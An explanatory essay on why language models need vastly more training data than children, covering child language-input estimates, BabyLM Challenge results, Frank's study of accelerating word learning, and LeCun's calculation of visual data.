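# Human and language model sample efficiency, and what the gap says about distance to general intelligence

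## The argument and the terms it uses

Sample efficiency measures how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are much less sample-efficient than people. Their developers train them on tens of trillions of words and word fragments, while a person encounters a few hundred million words at most by adulthood. The data gap is the ratio between those two amounts.

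Researchers and commentators disagree about what the gap in sample efficiency implies. Some conclude that the models store text without understanding it, so artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to learn and do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, is a long way off. Others conclude that a much better way of learning must exist, and that someone could find it with little warning. Some think the comparison is unfair, and others think the gap is real but unimportant.

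### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel estimates that the leading models of mid-2026 have roughly 5 trillion. Before training, the parameters have random values, so the output is gibberish.

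Software first splits the training text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A token averages about four characters, or three quarters of an English word, so a trillion tokens is about 750 billion words.

The first and longest phase of training is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then checks which token did come next and computes an error, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had given it. A probability of one half costs 0.69, a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6, and certainty in the right token costs nothing. The average of these errors is the loss:

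$$L = -\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $D$ is the number of tokens and $x_i$ is the token at position $i$. After each batch of text, the program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. Nobody has to label anything, because the tokens to be predicted are already in the text. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting model as having general competence in language and broad knowledge of the world, but no built-in tendency to do what a user wants.

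Later phases of training add that tendency, along with much of the skill at mathematics and programming. Developers first train the model further on smaller, curated sets of examples. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes the better-scored behaviour more likely. The scores can come from a second model that imitates the preferences of human raters or, where answers are easy to check, from a program that checks them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs SSI, described the usual procedure to Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025). The model may take thousands of steps towards a solution but gets a grade only at the end, and that one grade has to serve as the training signal for every step. Patel thinks of reinforcement learning as a way of manufacturing data, since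 developers use computation to find good attempts and then train the model to reproduce them. If he is right, the size of the pretraining text understates how much data a finished model has learned from.

Developers normally freeze a model's parameters when training ends. The model can still pick up a task from instructions or examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave Patel an early example in *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026). Around the time of GPT-2, he noticed that a model could continue the pattern in a list of house prices and floor areas, in effect fitting a line through the numbers. It did this badly, but it had never seen that exact problem before.

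### Samples, computation and parameters

"Efficiency" can refer to several quantities here, and improving one often worsens another. A learner is sample-efficient if it reaches a given loss with few training tokens ($D$), parameter-efficient if it does so with few parameters ($N$), and compute-efficient if it does so with few arithmetic operations. A standard network uses every parameter to process each token, so the number of operations grows roughly with $N \times D$. Developers choose $N$ and $D$ with the help of scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict the loss from these two numbers.

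*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) shows that sample efficiency can improve without a gain in compute efficiency. It fixes the text at 200 million tokens, about what Patel thinks a person hears and reads by adulthood, and sets no limit on computation. One experiment uses a trained model with 300 million parameters to teach a second model of the same size and design. The second model reaches a lower loss without any new text, so sample efficiency improves, but the process takes extra computation.

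Parameters and computation also trade off against each other. A small model can match a larger one if it trains on more tokens, but the returns diminish quickly. In the calculations of *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), doubling the computation to 3.34 times the minimum shrinks the model by only about another 11 percent. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that there is no agreed way to measure parameter efficiency. It discusses a measure from an earlier dissertation that divides by computing throughput as well as by parameters, which mixes parameters with computation.

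For most of the history of language models, text was plentiful and computation was scarce, so the best policy was to increase model size and token count together. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) contrasts this with training where text is scarce and extra computation can only be used for more epochs, which are passes over the unique tokens (the distinct text available). Up to four epochs are nearly as good as new text. Samuel Knoche (2026), in the LessWrong post *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, adds that developers have usually found it more economical to use new text anyway. The trillions of tokens in a training run are therefore the amount developers chose to use when text was plentiful, and they could have managed with fewer.

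A figure for sample efficiency also means little unless we know where the learner started. A prior is whatever a learner assumes, or is built to expect, before it sees any data. Knoche gives the example of a network that can look very slow when it starts from random parameters and very quick when it adapts after pretraining. The same problem arises with people, since a teenager may learn to drive in about 20 hours but has already spent some sixteen years watching things move.

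### From the data gap to distant AGI

Laid out in steps, the pessimistic argument goes like this:

1. Language models need vastly more data than people do to reach a comparable level.
2. A learner that understands what it is learning needs little data.
3. So language models memorize: they store particular training examples, where a person would learn a rule that also covers new cases.
4. So general intelligence is far away.

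The claim about how much data models need is empirical. People can check it by counting, once they agree on what to count, and rough counts of the data gap run from ten-thousandfold to nearly a millionfold. Making the comparison fair is harder. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, attempts a fair version in a comment under Knoche's post. He concedes that a teenager's 30 hours of practice isn't comparable to the data behind a self-driving car. But he says no existing general-purpose learning algorithm could train for the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds, then for 30 hours in a real car, and drive like a person. Knoche partly agrees, but gives about 60 percent odds that a much larger version of an existing algorithm could drive as well as a human after about two years of varied driving experience.

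The claim that understanding needs little data, by contrast, is conceptual. It concerns what understanding is, so counting tokens could not establish it. A comparison that Sutskever drew for Patel shows why the claim is appealing. One student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, works through every problem and memorizes the proof techniques. Another practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Asked which will have the better career, Patel picked the second. Sutskever agreed and added that current models resemble the first student, only more so.

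Some writers include learning efficiency in the definition of intelligence. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skills across a range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and how far the tasks depart from that experience. The data gap is automatically relevant to intelligence under this definition, because a system with unlimited training data can become skilled without being intelligent. Chollet doesn't present the definition as the only correct one. Applying it also takes more than counting words, since it compares learners that begin with similar priors.

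Even if both starting claims are true, the rest of the argument needs further assumptions. If understanding always needs little data, then a learner that needs a lot of data doesn't understand. To conclude that it only memorizes, we must also assume that there is nothing between understanding and memorization, and there might be, since a learner could find general rules slowly. The last step assumes that no amount of data will give this kind of learner general intelligence, and that nobody will find a better kind soon.

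The argument also depends on what "general intelligence" means. Yarrow Bouchard's *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025) defines it as a system's ability to think, plan, learn and solve problems as a human does, at a human level of competence. If learning as a human does includes learning from a few examples, a data-hungry system doesn't meet this definition, whatever else it can do. If general intelligence means only being able to do the work, the amount of data used in training doesn't matter. I suspect much of the disagreement about AGI and sample efficiency comes from this difference in definitions.

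### The same gap, the opposite conclusion

The data gap alone doesn't imply that general intelligence is far off. People learn from a few hundred million words, and the brain is a physical object that runs some learning procedure. So a procedure that efficient exists, and a researcher could work out how to build one. Sutskever reasons this way when he calls human learning "a proof that it can be done", though he allows that human neurons may do more computation than we think, which would make the job harder.

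Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), takes this idea furthest. He thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random, and he notes that the whole brain's design has to fit in a rather small genome. Nobody knows how that algorithm works, but people are looking for it. He expects that language models will never become AGI, and that a different approach will get there suddenly, with so little computation that one gaming graphics card might be enough to train it.

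An existence proof shows that something is possible, but not when it will happen or how much computation it will take. The brain could use little data but a lot of computation, as the second 300-million-parameter model did. Byrnes is aware of this, and says in his comments to Knoche that he expects AGI to need little computation mostly because of estimates of how much computing the brain does, rather than because of sample efficiency.

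The two conclusions are also closer than they look. When Knoche wrote in a post that Bouchard and Byrnes held nearly opposite views, Byrnes objected that the views sounded very compatible to him. Knoche changed the sentence to say that both think current algorithms lack something fundamental but differ over what this means for risk and timing. Bouchard counts data efficiency among six unsolved problems of basic research and thinks AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years, but she declines to guess beyond that. Byrnes guesses 5 to 25 years, so their forecasts overlap. They disagree about how quickly a missing idea could be found and put to use, which can't be determined from a ratio of word counts.

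Other positions reject or avoid the argument at an earlier step. Knoche holds that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, and that closing the rest will mostly take more computation. Patel thinks the gap is real and that scaling up current models cannot close it. But he thinks AI companies can earn a great deal anyway, because they can train directly for common tasks and spread the cost over billions of uses. Amodei told Patel that there is a real puzzle here, but that it probably doesn't matter. He places pretraining somewhere between human learning and human evolution, so he thinks the number of words a child encounters is the wrong comparison.

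## How much language children and models receive, and what a model learns from a child's share

Researchers estimate how much language children receive by recording samples and extrapolating. A child wears a recorder or a head-mounted camera at home, often for a whole day, and a transcriber or a program counts the words that people say nearby. The researchers convert this count to an hourly rate, then multiply it by the child's waking hours per day and age in days.

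In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank (2026) starts from hand-made transcripts of 42 children, who typically heard 1,537 words an hour. At 12 waking hours a day, that comes to about 561,000 words a month, or 6.7 million a year. A child one standard deviation above the average hears 1.7 times as many words, and a child one standard deviation below it hears about 60% as many. These totals assume that the hourly rate stays the same as the child grows. Frank checked this in four other sets of recordings and found no significant trend between 8 and 36 months. For older children, the constant rate is a guess, and the estimate leaves out reading.

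*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives wider bounds. Its upper limit for speech is about a million words a month, or 60 million by age five and about 200 million by age twenty. Two or three books a week would add roughly 10 million words a year, so a keen reader might reach 400 million by twenty. In homes where people talk little, a child may hear only 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by five and, without any reading, about 30 million by twenty.

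Other estimates fall between these bounds. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) puts the total at under 100 million words by age thirteen. *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (Vázquez Martínez and Yang, 2026) estimates that children aged two to three have heard 10 to 20 million words. It suggests that only half of those may be useful, because children spend most of the first year learning the sounds of their language.

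The low-input homes matter most for the argument about sample efficiency. Frank points out that a child who hears far less language than others can still reason about new tasks, such as learning the rules of a board game at school. So a few million words, together with the child's other experience, are enough for this kind of reasoning.

### The ratio depends on who is compared with what

Most leading developers no longer publish the size of their training sets, but Meta reported about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in 2024. In 2025, Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3, and Meta reported about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, a count that includes images as well as text. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) gives a more cautious estimate, that large models often train on 1 to 10 trillion words.

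At three quarters of a word per token, 15 trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words, and 40 trillion are about 30 trillion words. Dividing 30 trillion by the 34 million words that an average five-year-old has heard gives a data gap of about 890,000. The table gives the gap for other ages and homes. The low and high rows use Frank's 2023 bounds, and the average rows use his 2026 rate. Only the last row includes reading.

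| Person | Words received | Ratio at 15 trillion tokens | Ratio at 40 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 5, low | 6 million | 1,900,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Age 5, average | 34 million | 330,000 | 890,000 |
| Age 5, high | 60 million | 190,000 | 500,000 |
| Age 13, low | 16 million | 720,000 | 1,900,000 |
| Age 13, average | 88 million | 130,000 | 340,000 |
| Age 13, high | 156 million | 72,000 | 190,000 |
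| Age 20, low | 30 million | 380,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Age 20, average | 135 million | 84,000 | 220,000 |
| Age 20, high, with reading | 400 million | 28,000 | 75,000 |

Published ratios vary even more, mostly because writers choose different models. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) say in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that models need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as children. If a child receives 100 million words, that means 100 billion to a trillion words for a model. Frank (2023) used GPT-3, with half a trillion tokens of training data, and DeepMind's Chinchilla, with a trillion. Dividing GPT-3's tokens by a keen reader's 400 million words gives about 1,250, and dividing Chinchilla's by the 6 million words of a five-year-old in a quiet home gives about 170,000. Both calculations treat each token as a word, which inflates the ratios by a third.

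Hu and colleagues give a gap of five to six orders of magnitude. Six orders is hard to reconcile with their own count of 100 million words for children, since a million times that is 100 trillion words, over three times the largest training set above. The top of the range fits a young child better than a teenager.

The number of training tokens grew about eightyfold from GPT-3 to Llama 4 Scout, while children's learning did not change. To find out what a model learns from the amount of language a child receives, researchers have to train one on only that much text.

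### Training on 100 million words

In the Strict track of the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly research competition that began in 2023, entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, roughly what a thirteen-year-old has heard. The Strict-Small track allows 10 million, roughly what a two-year-old has heard. The organisers supply a body of text that includes 29 million words of transcribed conversation with children. The rest is children's books, film subtitles, adult dialogue and Wikipedia articles in simple English. Since 2024, entrants have been allowed to use their own text within the same limits.

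Limiting how much text a model can use doesn't limit how many times it can read that text. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a thousand-word article read ten times, which uses a thousand words of the text budget but provides ten thousand words of exposure. The first two competitions limited only the text. Since 2025 the organisers have also limited exposure to a billion words in the Strict track and 100 million in Strict-Small, which usually allows ten passes. They consider hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child, though they accept that remembering a sentence might work a little like hearing it again.

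Most of the scoring needs no conversation with the model. The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ slightly, only one of which is grammatical, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, and guessing scores 50 percent. EWoK tests world knowledge similarly, with plausible and implausible scenarios. For GLUE, a set of tests of reading comprehension and inference, the organisers train each model further on labelled examples. When they prompted the baseline models with the task instead, the models often scored no better than chance.

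The best result so far under the original rules came in 2024 from a model called GPT-BERT. Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel designed it to combine two kinds of training. GPT-style models learn by next-token prediction, while a BERT-style model fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Charpentier and Samuel shifted the second kind of prediction by one position, so that a single network could learn both tasks. They found that about one part next-token prediction to seven parts filling in worked well. Hu and colleagues report these scores, in percent:

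| Test | GPT-BERT, 100 million words | GPT-BERT, 10 million words | Best baseline, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (grammar) | 86.1 | 81.2 | 69.2 |
| BLiMP supplement (dialogue and other phenomena) | 76.8 | 69.4 | 66.5 |
| GLUE (language understanding) | 81.5 | 76.5 | 68.4 |
| EWoK (world knowledge) | 58.4 | 54.6 | 51.9 |

On BLiMP, GPT-BERT came within 2.5 percentage points of the human score, and training it on a tenth of the text lowered its score by only 5 points. So a model doesn't need trillions of tokens to tell most grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. But on EWoK, which tests world knowledge, GPT-BERT had the highest score in the competition with only 58.4 percent, and most entries were near chance.

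GPT-BERT's success does not come only from a better design. In 2024, entries that used more computation tended to score higher, and the winners of the early competitions made many passes over their text. This was one reason for the limit on exposure. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, found no strong relationship between computation and score in the two text-only tracks once the limit was in place. The organisers also retrained GPT-BERT within the limit, as a baseline, and it still beat every 2025 entry in the Strict track. It averaged 63.0 on the language tasks, against 58.4 for the winning entry. In Strict-Small, one entry edged ahead of it, by 58.3 to 57.3, by concentrating training on the words that the model found hardest to predict. (These averages cover different tests from those in the table.)

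### Curricula, images and teachers

Several ideas from child development have done badly. The most popular is curriculum learning, ordering the text from simple to difficult. Hu and colleagues compared methods statistically across the 2024 entries and found that those with curricula scored 3.6 points lower than otherwise expected, a difference just short of statistical significance. Attempts to build linguistic knowledge into the model did worse, at 7.3 points lower. New training objectives and better-chosen text each added between 4 and 5 points. The comparison is only a rough guide, because entrants chose their own methods and a weak team may have picked a popular idea. But curricula were popular again in 2025 and still did not produce the best models.

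Adding pictures has not helped either. In 2024 three teams trained models on captioned images along with text, and none beat the organisers' baselines. In 2025 only one team entered, and its model did worse than the baselines on both text and vision. One paper at the accompanying workshop did beat the baselines, and argued that the competition's preprocessed images had been limiting models' performance. Captioned photographs are also a poor substitute for a child's surroundings, so these results are weak evidence about whether the senses explain children's efficiency.

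Another track let a small model learn from a larger "teacher" model, which could correct or grade its writing, somewhat as a parent might. The winning team had the teacher grade the small model's stories for coherence, readability and creativity, and its entry narrowly beat the track's baseline. However, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry with a teacher outperformed the models in the Strict track. The organisers have now merged the image and teacher tracks into the main ones.

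The rules count every word that the teacher model writes for the small model, but not the text that trained the teacher. The same is true when entrants have a large model write simple stories as training text. A small model that does well after training on such stories has benefited indirectly from a much larger training set, so its success is weaker evidence of what a model can learn from a child's share of words.

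Work from 2026 mostly extends these results. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lets a model learn how to split words into pieces during training, whereas developers normally fix the splits beforehand. With 100 million words, this raised a GPT-2 model's BLiMP score from 74.7 to 78.2, though its average over six tests barely changed. A DeBERTa model, which has a different design, gained 4.3 points on the same average. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) limited training to 102 million Chinese words. The winning team trained its model to predict the pronunciation of characters as well as the text.

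The grammar result extends beyond English. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) assembles child-appropriate text in 45 languages, and its models for the best-resourced languages typically scored above 80 percent on a grammar test. The project also trained a single multilingual model. A small Qwen3 model, trained on vastly more text, outperformed it in most languages but did worse in eight.

### What small models cannot do

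In-context learning is another weakness, and it matters more for general intelligence than world knowledge does. In 2025 the organisers tried again to replace extra training with prompts, and again concluded that 100 million words were too few. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research on induction heads, which are parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and continue it. In-context learning seems to need these heads, and in that research they developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Ten passes over the Strict corpus come to just over a billion tokens. A five-year-old can learn a new game from a short explanation after hearing perhaps a hundredth as many words as that research suggests a network needs before it can learn in context.

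The 2025 workshop also tested models' understanding of conversational implication, such as noticing when an answer is evasive or needlessly long. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children. In a test where models had to choose past tenses for invented verbs such as "veed", scores stayed flat for the first 10 to 50 million words of training and then began to rise. The organisers suggest that the models might have moved from memorizing to generalizing at that point, but they haven't tested this.

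Hu and colleagues suggest that models may score poorly on EWoK because the text lacks the knowledge, or because current designs learn regularities of language more easily than facts about objects and people. *Baby Scale* offers some evidence on this. Feng and colleagues trained models on speech from BabyView, a collection of videos from cameras that young children wore at home. The 20 English-speaking families they used supplied 2.8 million tokens, 725,000 of them from the most heavily recorded family.

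Training a small GPT-2 model on all the families' speech instead of one family's raised its grammar score from an average of 55 percent to 67 percent. The correlation between its judgments and people's judgments of which words are similar in meaning rose from 0.05 to 0.15, which is still weak. Its world knowledge score stayed at 50 percent, the same as guessing. The researchers then trained models on up to 200 million words of family conversations invented by GPT-4, and scores on all four tests, including world knowledge, improved steadily.

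This suggests that the content of the text is part of the problem. People at home rarely explain to a toddler what happens when a cup falls, since the toddler can watch. But the GPT-4 conversations were much more plentiful as well as richer, which makes the experiment hard to interpret. All the BabyView speech together amounts to about five months of listening at Frank's average rate, so a model was unlikely to learn much about the world from it.

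The follow-up *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (Feng and Frank, October 2026) compared individual children more carefully. Feng and Frank trained 144 models, each on 100,000 words from the home of one of 16 children, which is less than a child hears in a week. They then tested each model on unfamiliar speech from every home. A model predicted speech from its own child's home better by 0.77 bits per word, giving each word about 1.7 times the probability on average. The advantage was still detectable in recordings made 6 to 12 months later.

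About 95 percent of this advantage came from vocabulary, specifically words that were absent from the model's training sample and made up only 6 percent of the test. They could be names, household expressions or transcription errors. A much simpler program that only counts short runs of words produced nearly the same pattern of similarity between homes. Mixing speech from more children, while keeping the total at 100,000 words, made the models better at predicting speech from children's homes in general but didn't clearly improve their grammar. At this scale, a model learns which words people use in its training data, and little in the results requires it to have learned more than that.

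### Is a grammar score a measure of competence?

Feng and Frank don't treat their grammar scores as a direct measure of grammatical competence, partly because results vary so much between constructions. Vázquez Martínez and Yang go further and object to the method itself. Young children can't reliably say whether a sentence is grammatical, so there are no scores from children to compare with a model's. Researchers usually study what children say in ordinary conversation instead. BLiMP's template-generated sentences also often have odd meanings, and it's unclear how that affects the answers.

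Vázquez Martínez and Yang therefore built a test from real conversations between 12 mothers and their two- and three-year-olds. They found every place where a child said "the" or "a" before a noun, gave a model as much of the preceding conversation as would fit, and recorded the probability it assigned to each word. They applied two criteria to the children and 45 models.

One criterion is whether the speaker combines articles and nouns freely. A child who had merely memorized phrases might say "the bathroom" and "a bath" but never "a bathroom" or "the bath". The researchers measured the share of nouns that appeared with both articles and compared it with the share predicted for a speaker who combines them by a general rule. The prediction allows for most nouns being rare and most being used more often with one article than the other. The children's share was 0.251, close to the predicted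 0.242.

The other criterion is whether the speaker uses articles to fit the conversation. After a mother mentions "an itch", her child may call it "the itch", because they both now know which one is meant. Adults talking to each other changed the article in this situation 21.5 percent of the time, and children talking to their mothers did so 22.6 percent of the time.

Thirty of the models passed the test of free combination, including some trained on only 10 million words. But the ones trained on 10 million words changed articles far too often, around 43 percent of the time, as though their choices depended little on what had already come up. Only two models passed both tests, one trained on 100 million words and the other on 30 billion. One BabyLM baseline chose the same article as the child nearly 90 percent of the time and still failed the test of conversational use, so a high score on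 choosing the right word does not guarantee that a model uses it as people do.

This is good evidence that grammar scores overstate what small models know, but the passes and failures need careful interpretation. A model passed if its results did not differ significantly from the human benchmark, and the data came from just 12 children. The 30-billion-word model passed with a switching rate of 23.9 percent, while the BabyLM baseline failed with a only slightly higher rate of 24.7 percent. More text did not guarantee a pass, since a model trained on 156 billion words failed the test of free combination. The smaller successful model needed 5 to 10 times as many words as the children had heard, far fewer than a hundred thousand times as many.

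### Children speed up

All these tests measure how much a learner has learned after a given amount of language. Frank's 2026 study instead compares the shapes of learning curves. It uses vocabulary checklists that parents had filled in at least three times for each of 1,841 children, so Frank could follow the same child over time. The children were between 8 and 36 months old and were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese.

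Researchers often picture word learning as filling buckets. Each word has its own bucket, every time the child hears the word a drop falls in, and when the bucket is full the child knows the word. Frank's version, the accelerating accumulator, allows the drops to get bigger as the child grows. The probability that child $i$ says word $j$ is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}}{1 + e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}}$$

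where $\delta_j$ is the difficulty of the word and $\theta_i$ is the child's ability. When the two are equal, the probability is one half. Ability grows with age $t$ according to

$$\theta_i(t) = \xi_i + \kappa_i \log\left(\frac{t}{a_0}\right) + \log H$$

Here $\xi_i$ is the child's basic efficiency, $a_0$ is a reference age of 18 months, and $H$ is the number of waking hours in a month. The exponent $\kappa_i$ is the acceleration. Putting the two formulas together gives the odds that the child says the word:

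$$\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = H\, e^{\xi_i - \delta_j} \left(\frac{t}{a_0}\right)^{\kappa_i}$$

If $\kappa$ is 1, the drops stay the same size, and doubling a child's age doubles the odds that the child says any given word. If $\kappa$ is 12, doubling the age multiplies the odds by $2^{12}$, or 4,096, and going from 20 to 22 months old roughly triples them. Children hear words at a roughly constant rate over this period, so age is also a proxy for the total amount of language they have received.

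Across the five sets of data, Frank estimates the average exponent at between 10.6 and 13.3, and the fitted model puts over 99 percent of children above 1. Without acceleration, the model would have to spread the learning of these words from 5 months of age to 254 months, or 21 years. Frank also predicted the latest checklist for each of 371 Norwegian children from their earlier ones. With five earlier checklists, allowing for acceleration improved the prediction for 92 percent of the children. The model also implies that as children get older, they need to hear a word far fewer times before saying it. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, whereas a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo.

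For comparison, Frank trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on 24 million words of transcribed conversation with children, about as many words as a three-year-old has heard. He tracked how the models' error on individual words fell during training and fitted a curve whose slope is in the same units as $\kappa$. The slopes clustered around 1, which means learning did not accelerate. That might have been a result of following a single training run, which repeats the same text many times, so he also trained 180 models separately on samples ranging from half a million words to the full 24 million. They showed no acceleration either.

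The two estimates came from different statistical methods, which could have created the difference. Frank therefore reanalyzed the children's data with the method he had used for the models, and still found high exponents. In one English sample, the exponent was 8.2 before correcting for the blurring that comes from averaging many children together, and 13.2 after.

Frank also compared children's and models' returns on new data, using a scaling law for the models. By the fitted formula, doubling the text always removes the same share of a model's remaining avoidable error, about 20 percent, whether the model has read one million words or ten million. Children's returns rise as they get older. The constant share for models follows from the type of formula Frank chose, so the evidence for it is that the formula fits the models' results very closely.

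This is the most direct evidence that children and standard language models learn differently, rather than only starting from different places, but it has clear limits. Parents report which words they have heard a child say, so a child who becomes more talkative will seem to have learned faster. The averages are stable, but individual children's exponents are uncertain. The language models were small, shared one old design, and trained on no more than 24 million words, so the study can't show whether a much larger model would begin to accelerate later. Frank fitted curves to existing data and did not test experimentally what makes children's learning accelerate. He calls acceleration only a candidate explanation for the data gap.

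Age is the biggest complication, because a child of 30 months has not only heard more language than a child of 15 months but also has a better memory and processes speech faster. Some of the acceleration could come from the brain maturing, and some from learning to learn, as when a child uses familiar words to work out what an unfamiliar one means. Frank thinks a change in the language children receive is a less likely cause, because parents do not closely adjust their speech to a child's level and ordering the text by difficulty hasn't helped models. A model might learn to learn through training, but if most of the acceleration comes from maturation, a better way of learning from text would not reproduce it.

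## Whether sight and the other senses make up the difference

Word counts leave out most of what a child experiences. Babies spend about a year watching, touching and dropping things before they say much, and all of that might count as training data. If it does, children may be learning from at least as much data as language models. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years, has made this argument with a short calculation since at least 2024.

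LeCun thinks that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, because text contains too little about the physical world, and that AI should learn from video instead. But if his figures are right, people need as much data as models do, and the first step of the pessimistic argument is wrong.

### LeCun's calculation

In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard, LeCun put the whole comparison on one slide:

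- A language model trains on 10 trillion tokens. At 2 bytes per token, that is 20 trillion bytes, or 20 terabytes.
- A child is awake for 16,000 hours in its first four years, which is 57.6 million seconds.
- The optic nerves, which connect the eyes to the brain, contain 2 million fibres.
- Each fibre carries about 10 bytes a second, so together they carry 20 megabytes a second.

Multiplying the child's figures and dividing by the model's gives

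$$\frac{(2 \times 10^6) \times 10 \times (5.76 \times 10^7)}{10^{13} \times 2} \approx 58$$

LeCun rounds this to 50 times more data for the child than for the model. At that rate, a child's eyes send the brain more data in 300 hours, about a month of waking life, than all the model's training text contains.

The figures for waking hours and the number of fibres are reasonable. Two bytes per token is a little low. Two bytes can store a token's number in a vocabulary of up to 65,536 entries, but the token stands for about four characters of text, which normally take four bytes. Using four bytes would only double the estimate of the model's data, but the figure of 10 bytes per fibre matters much more.

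In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006), Koch, McLean and colleagues measured how much information these fibres carry. They recorded from cells in guinea pig retinas while playing videos that imitated the movement an animal sees in natural scenes. The cells sent an average of 6 to 13 bits a second, depending on their type. A guinea pig's eye has about 100,000 such cells, so the whole retina sends about 875,000 bits a second. A human eye has about ten times as many, which gives roughly 10 megabits a second, or a little over one byte a second per fibre.

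LeCun's rate is close to the most the optic nerve could carry. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put that limit at 100 megabits a second per eye, or 12.5 bytes a second per fibre, if very strong stimuli make every fibre fire 50 times a second. The cells that Koch and colleagues recorded fired only 3 to 8 times a second on average. An online fact-check, *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, contrasts LeCun's 20 megabytes a second with an estimate of 8.75 megabits a second per eye, or about 2 megabytes a second for both eyes.

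LeCun later changed his figures. *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him as saying that the optic nerve carries about one megabyte a second and that a large model trains on about 100 terabytes of text. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he told a conference in Paris in 2026 that a four-year-old has seen about as much data as there is text on the internet. His estimate for the eyes had fallen about tenfold and his estimate for text had risen fivefold, so the child's fiftyfold lead disappeared.

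The table extends the calculation to age twelve, assuming 5,000 waking hours a year after age four. The measured rate is 10 megabits a second for each eye. The text is Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens at four bytes each, or 144 terabytes (TB).

| Age | Waking hours | Both eyes, LeCun's 2024 rate | Both eyes, measured rate | Measured total as a multiple of Qwen3's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16,000 | 1,150 TB | 144 TB | 1.0 |
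| 8 | 36,000 | 2,590 TB | 324 TB | 2.3 |
| 12 | 56,000 | 4,030 TB | 504 TB | 3.5 |

So LeCun's later version is right. In bytes, a four-year-old and a large language model have received about the same amount of data, and a twelve-year-old has received a few times more. The words an average child has heard by twelve take up less than half a gigabyte, about a millionth of what the eyes have sent. The comparison slightly understates the data that many current models receive, because they also train on images, which the text figure leaves out.

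Senses other than sight add little to the total. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reproduces estimates from the 1980s that put sight at 10 million bits a second, touch at 1 million, hearing and smell at 100,000 each, and taste at 1,000. The estimates are rough, and nobody has published a modern total for touch.

### Which bits to count

These totals treat a byte from the eye as equal to a byte of text, which is the weakest part of the argument. The visual system discards information at every stage, so the child's total depends heavily on where we measure it. These are the totals by age twelve:

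| What is counted | Bits per second | Total by age 12 | Compared with 144 TB of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals in the cones of both eyes | 3.2 billion | 81,000 TB | 560 times as much |
| Maximum capacity of the optic nerves | 200 million | 5,040 TB | 35 times as much |
| Measured output of both retinas | 20 million | 504 TB | 3.5 times as much |
| Signals reaching the visual cortex | 10,000 | 0.25 TB | 1/570 as much |
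| Behaviour | 10 | 0.00025 TB | 1/570,000 as much |

The figures for the cones, behaviour and the optic nerves' capacity come from Zheng and Meister, and the cortex figure comes from *The restless brain*, a review of brain activity. Cones are the light-sensitive cells we use in daylight. Their signals are the rawest data the eye produces, and circuits in the retina compress them before they reach the brain, so estimates of visual data depend heavily on where the signals are counted. A LessWrong post, *Data and "tokens" a 30 year old human "trains" on*, counted them at the receptors and got 153 petabytes (153,000 terabytes) by age thirty. When commenters objected that the optic nerve carries far less, the author redid the calculation at 10 megabits a second and got 0.78 petabytes, about 200 times less.

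Even the measured output of the retina contains a lot of repetition. Koch and colleagues treated every cell as an independent channel, although they knew neighbouring cells respond to overlapping parts of the scene. The two eyes see almost the same thing, and a child who spends an afternoon in one room sees the same walls for hours. Nobody has measured how much information several years of sight would contain without the repetition.

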